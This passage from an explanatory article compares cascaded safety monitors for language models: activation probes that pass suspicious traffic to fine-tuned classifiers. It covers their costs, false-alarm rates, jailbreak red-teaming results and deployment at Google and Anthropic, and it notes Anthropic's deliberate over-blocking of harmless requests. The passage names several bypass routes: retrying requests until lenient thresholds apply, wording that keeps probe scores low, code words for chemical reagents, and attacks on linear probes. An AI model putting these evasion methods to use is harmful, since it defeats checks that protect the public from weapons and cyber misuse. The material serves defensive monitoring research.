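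The best cascade with Gemini 2.5 Flash sent about 8% of cases to Flash and had a lower weighted error than Flash alone. The paper reports that this cascade cost roughly a fiftieth as much as Flash alone. Sending more cases than that to Flash increased the error. Flash was also a better second stage than the more expensive Gemini 2.5 Pro at every cost.

Which cases go to Flash matters more here than how many. The probe alone had an error of 2.64%, and Flash alone had an error of 2.04%. If Flash had judged a random 8% of cases, the combined error would have been about 2.59%. For the combined error to fall below 2.04%, the cases sent to Flash had to include a much larger share of the probe's mistakes than a random 8% would.

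The size of the improvement is uncertain. The error bars are wide and overlap for most of the cascades and single monitors, and the researchers chose the best points on the test data. The cost figure is also hard to reconcile with the share of cases passed to Flash. By the cost formula, passing on 8% of cases, if they were of average length, would cost about a twelfth as much as running Flash on everything. An appendix gives the share for the same cascade as about 3%, which would reduce the cost to about a thirty-third. The cases passed on may have been shorter than average, since some test inputs run to a million tokens. The saving is large by any of these figures, so cost is a stronger reason than accuracy to use this cascade.

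Kramár and colleagues also consider choosing at random between two pairs of thresholds, which can achieve a cost between those of the two pairs. They warn against doing this to block misuse, because an attacker could repeat a request until the more lenient pair was chosen.

### Anthropic's cascades

In Anthropic's 2025 study of reused representations, Cunningham and colleagues tested cascades whose first stage could only clear a prompt or pass it to the second. The second stage was always a classifier fine-tuned from the largest model. The first stages they compared included small language models, a probe, and a copy of the largest model with only its last layer retrained.

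The best probe averaged each token's score equally with the running score before it, then took the highest of these smoothed scores. With this probe or the retrained layer as the first stage, the cascade used less than a tenth as much compute as the large classifier alone, with little loss in log-space AUROC.

The better first stage depends on the compute budget. In the researchers' illustrative figures, the probe uses 0.1% of the large model's computation and the retrained layer uses 4.25%. With a 5% budget, the probe leaves enough computation to send 4.9% of harmless prompts to the large model, while the retrained layer leaves enough for only 0.75%. The probe did best at budgets below 5%, and the retrained layer generally did better at higher ones.

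Some cascades slightly outperformed the large classifier alone, even without averaging. The researchers think this is because the two stages made different errors, so a lenient first stage removed many of the large classifier's false alarms and few of its correct ones. They caution that this advantage might not hold against an attacker. Anyone who finds wording that reliably keeps the probe's score low can bypass the stronger classifier, and nobody had yet attacked these cascades directly.

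*Constitutional Classifiers++* supplies that test. Its probe reads activations from every layer of Claude Sonnet 4.5 while the model writes its reply. During training, the builders average the probe's scores over 16 tokens at a time so a single odd token can't raise an alarm. When the score passes a threshold, a fine-tuned Claude Haiku 4.5 reads the user's prompt and the reply together. Reading both helps against attackers who have the model use code words, such as "food flavourings" for chemical reagents, because the reply can look innocent on its own.

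The system then combines the two scores, taken before the sigmoid:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score.

If the probe gives +2 and Haiku gives −3, the final score is −0.25. A confident classifier score can therefore outweigh the probe's score, but the monitor may still flag an attacker who fools only the classifier.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* compares this system with three earlier ones. A serious jailbreak here means one that got detailed answers to more than five of eight target questions about weapons:

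| System | Relative compute | Serious jailbreaks found | Attempts | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompt and reply | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for both | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two language models | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with a probe | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The fall from 27.8% to 3.5% agrees with the compute formula. In the cascade of two language models, the first stage used a third as much compute as the second and passed on about 10% of traffic, so the total was 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 times the compute of running the second stage on everything. The probe uses almost no compute and passed on 5.5% of traffic, for a total of 0.055, about an eighth as much. The probe cascade used about a fortieth of the single classifier's compute, but some of that saving came from newer, more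 efficient models. Updating the second-stage classifier alone cut its compute to a third.

The evidence that adding a probe reduces false alarms is fairly weak. Anthropic's paper reports an 87% drop in refusals of harmless queries, from 0.38% for its first published system to 0.05%. The drop is only about a third when measured against the paper's own version of that older design, which refused 0.073% of traffic. A cascade of two language models also refused less than the cascade with the probe. The probe did clearly reduce the compute required.

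The second stage removed nearly all of the probe's false alarms. The full system flagged about one of every 100 exchanges that the probe sent to the second stage. If the probe had blocked users directly at the same threshold, it would have refused 5.5% of traffic.

It is also unclear whether adding the probe made the system harder to break. Even if the new system were just as vulnerable as the cascade of two language models, 198,000 independent attempts would have produced at most one serious jailbreak about half the time. The system is at least not an easy target, since attackers spent an estimated 1,700 hours on it without finding a jailbreak that worked on all eight questions. Anthropic suggests that activations are much harder for an attacker to manipulate than a model's output. McKenzie and colleagues are more cautious and cite work in which targeted attacks fooled linear probes, often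 using access to the model's internals.

### What Google and Anthropic use

Kramár and colleagues write that their findings informed Google DeepMind's deployment of probes to detect misuse, including cyberattacks, in the public versions of Gemini. They don't say which design Google deployed, or whether a prompted classifier checks the probes' alarms.

Anthropic says in its paper that it uses its probe cascade to guard Claude Sonnet 4.5. The 0.05% figure comes from a shadow deployment in December 2025, in which the system scored real traffic without affecting what users saw.

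Anthropic gives less detail about how the classifiers on its newer models work, and the two documents described here don't mention probes. The *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 (September 2026) says that classifiers block dangerous requests in biology and cybersecurity. The cybersecurity classifiers raise fewer false alarms than those of Fable 5 did at launch, but more than those of Claude Opus 5. In a post on Fable 5, Anthropic says it deliberately set a wide "safety margin", blocking some harmless requests to be surer of stopping harmful ones.

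NeuralTrust, a security company, describes the cybersecurity safeguards on Opus 5 as a probe that screens all traffic and passes suspicious conversations to a trained language-model classifier. Cyber Security News reports that Anthropic introduced six cybersecurity probes with Claude Opus 4.6. Both accounts fit the published design, but they are second-hand.

Anthropic also reduces false alarms by adjusting its safeguards for verified security professionals. Its support page describes three levels of access for them, with different safeguards at each level, on models that include Claude Mythos 5.2 and Opus 5.5. These customers send many of the harmless requests that look most like attacks, so changing the rules for them may prevent false alarms that a better probe couldn't. The cascade is one of several safeguards, which also include self-assessment that runs in the background.

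### When a combination isn't worth it

A cascade saves money on every case but costs money to build. Someone has to label examples, train the probe, set the thresholds and connect it to the software that runs the model. If this costs F and the classifier costs c per case, the cascade pays for itself after

F / ((1 − k) × c)

cases, ignoring the cost of running the probe. Suppose the classifier costs a tenth of a cent per conversation, the work on the probe costs $20,000, and the probe passes on 5% of traffic. (These prices are invented.) The break-even point is about 21 million conversations. A company with a million conversations a year would spend $1,000 a year by running the classifier on everything, and should do that.

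Frequent model updates raise F, because each one may require collecting new activations, retraining the probe and setting new thresholds. If the service in the example had to repeat this work every month, it would need 21 million conversations a month to break even. Duan's realignment method might lower that cost, but the thresholds would still need checking.

A company that can't read the monitored model's activations can use a small text classifier as the first stage instead of a probe, but this saves less. In Anthropic's cascade of two language models, the first stage accounted for 77% of the total cost, even though its model was a third the size of the second.

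A cascade may also be the wrong choice when a single miss would be very harmful and the operator can afford to run the classifier on all traffic. The probe's score can instead be averaged with the classifier's, so that the probe cannot clear a case alone. Extra stages also add software, and *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports that bugs in the surrounding infrastructure created effective jailbreaks during development. Delay is a smaller concern, since only the cases passed to the second stage have to wait for it.
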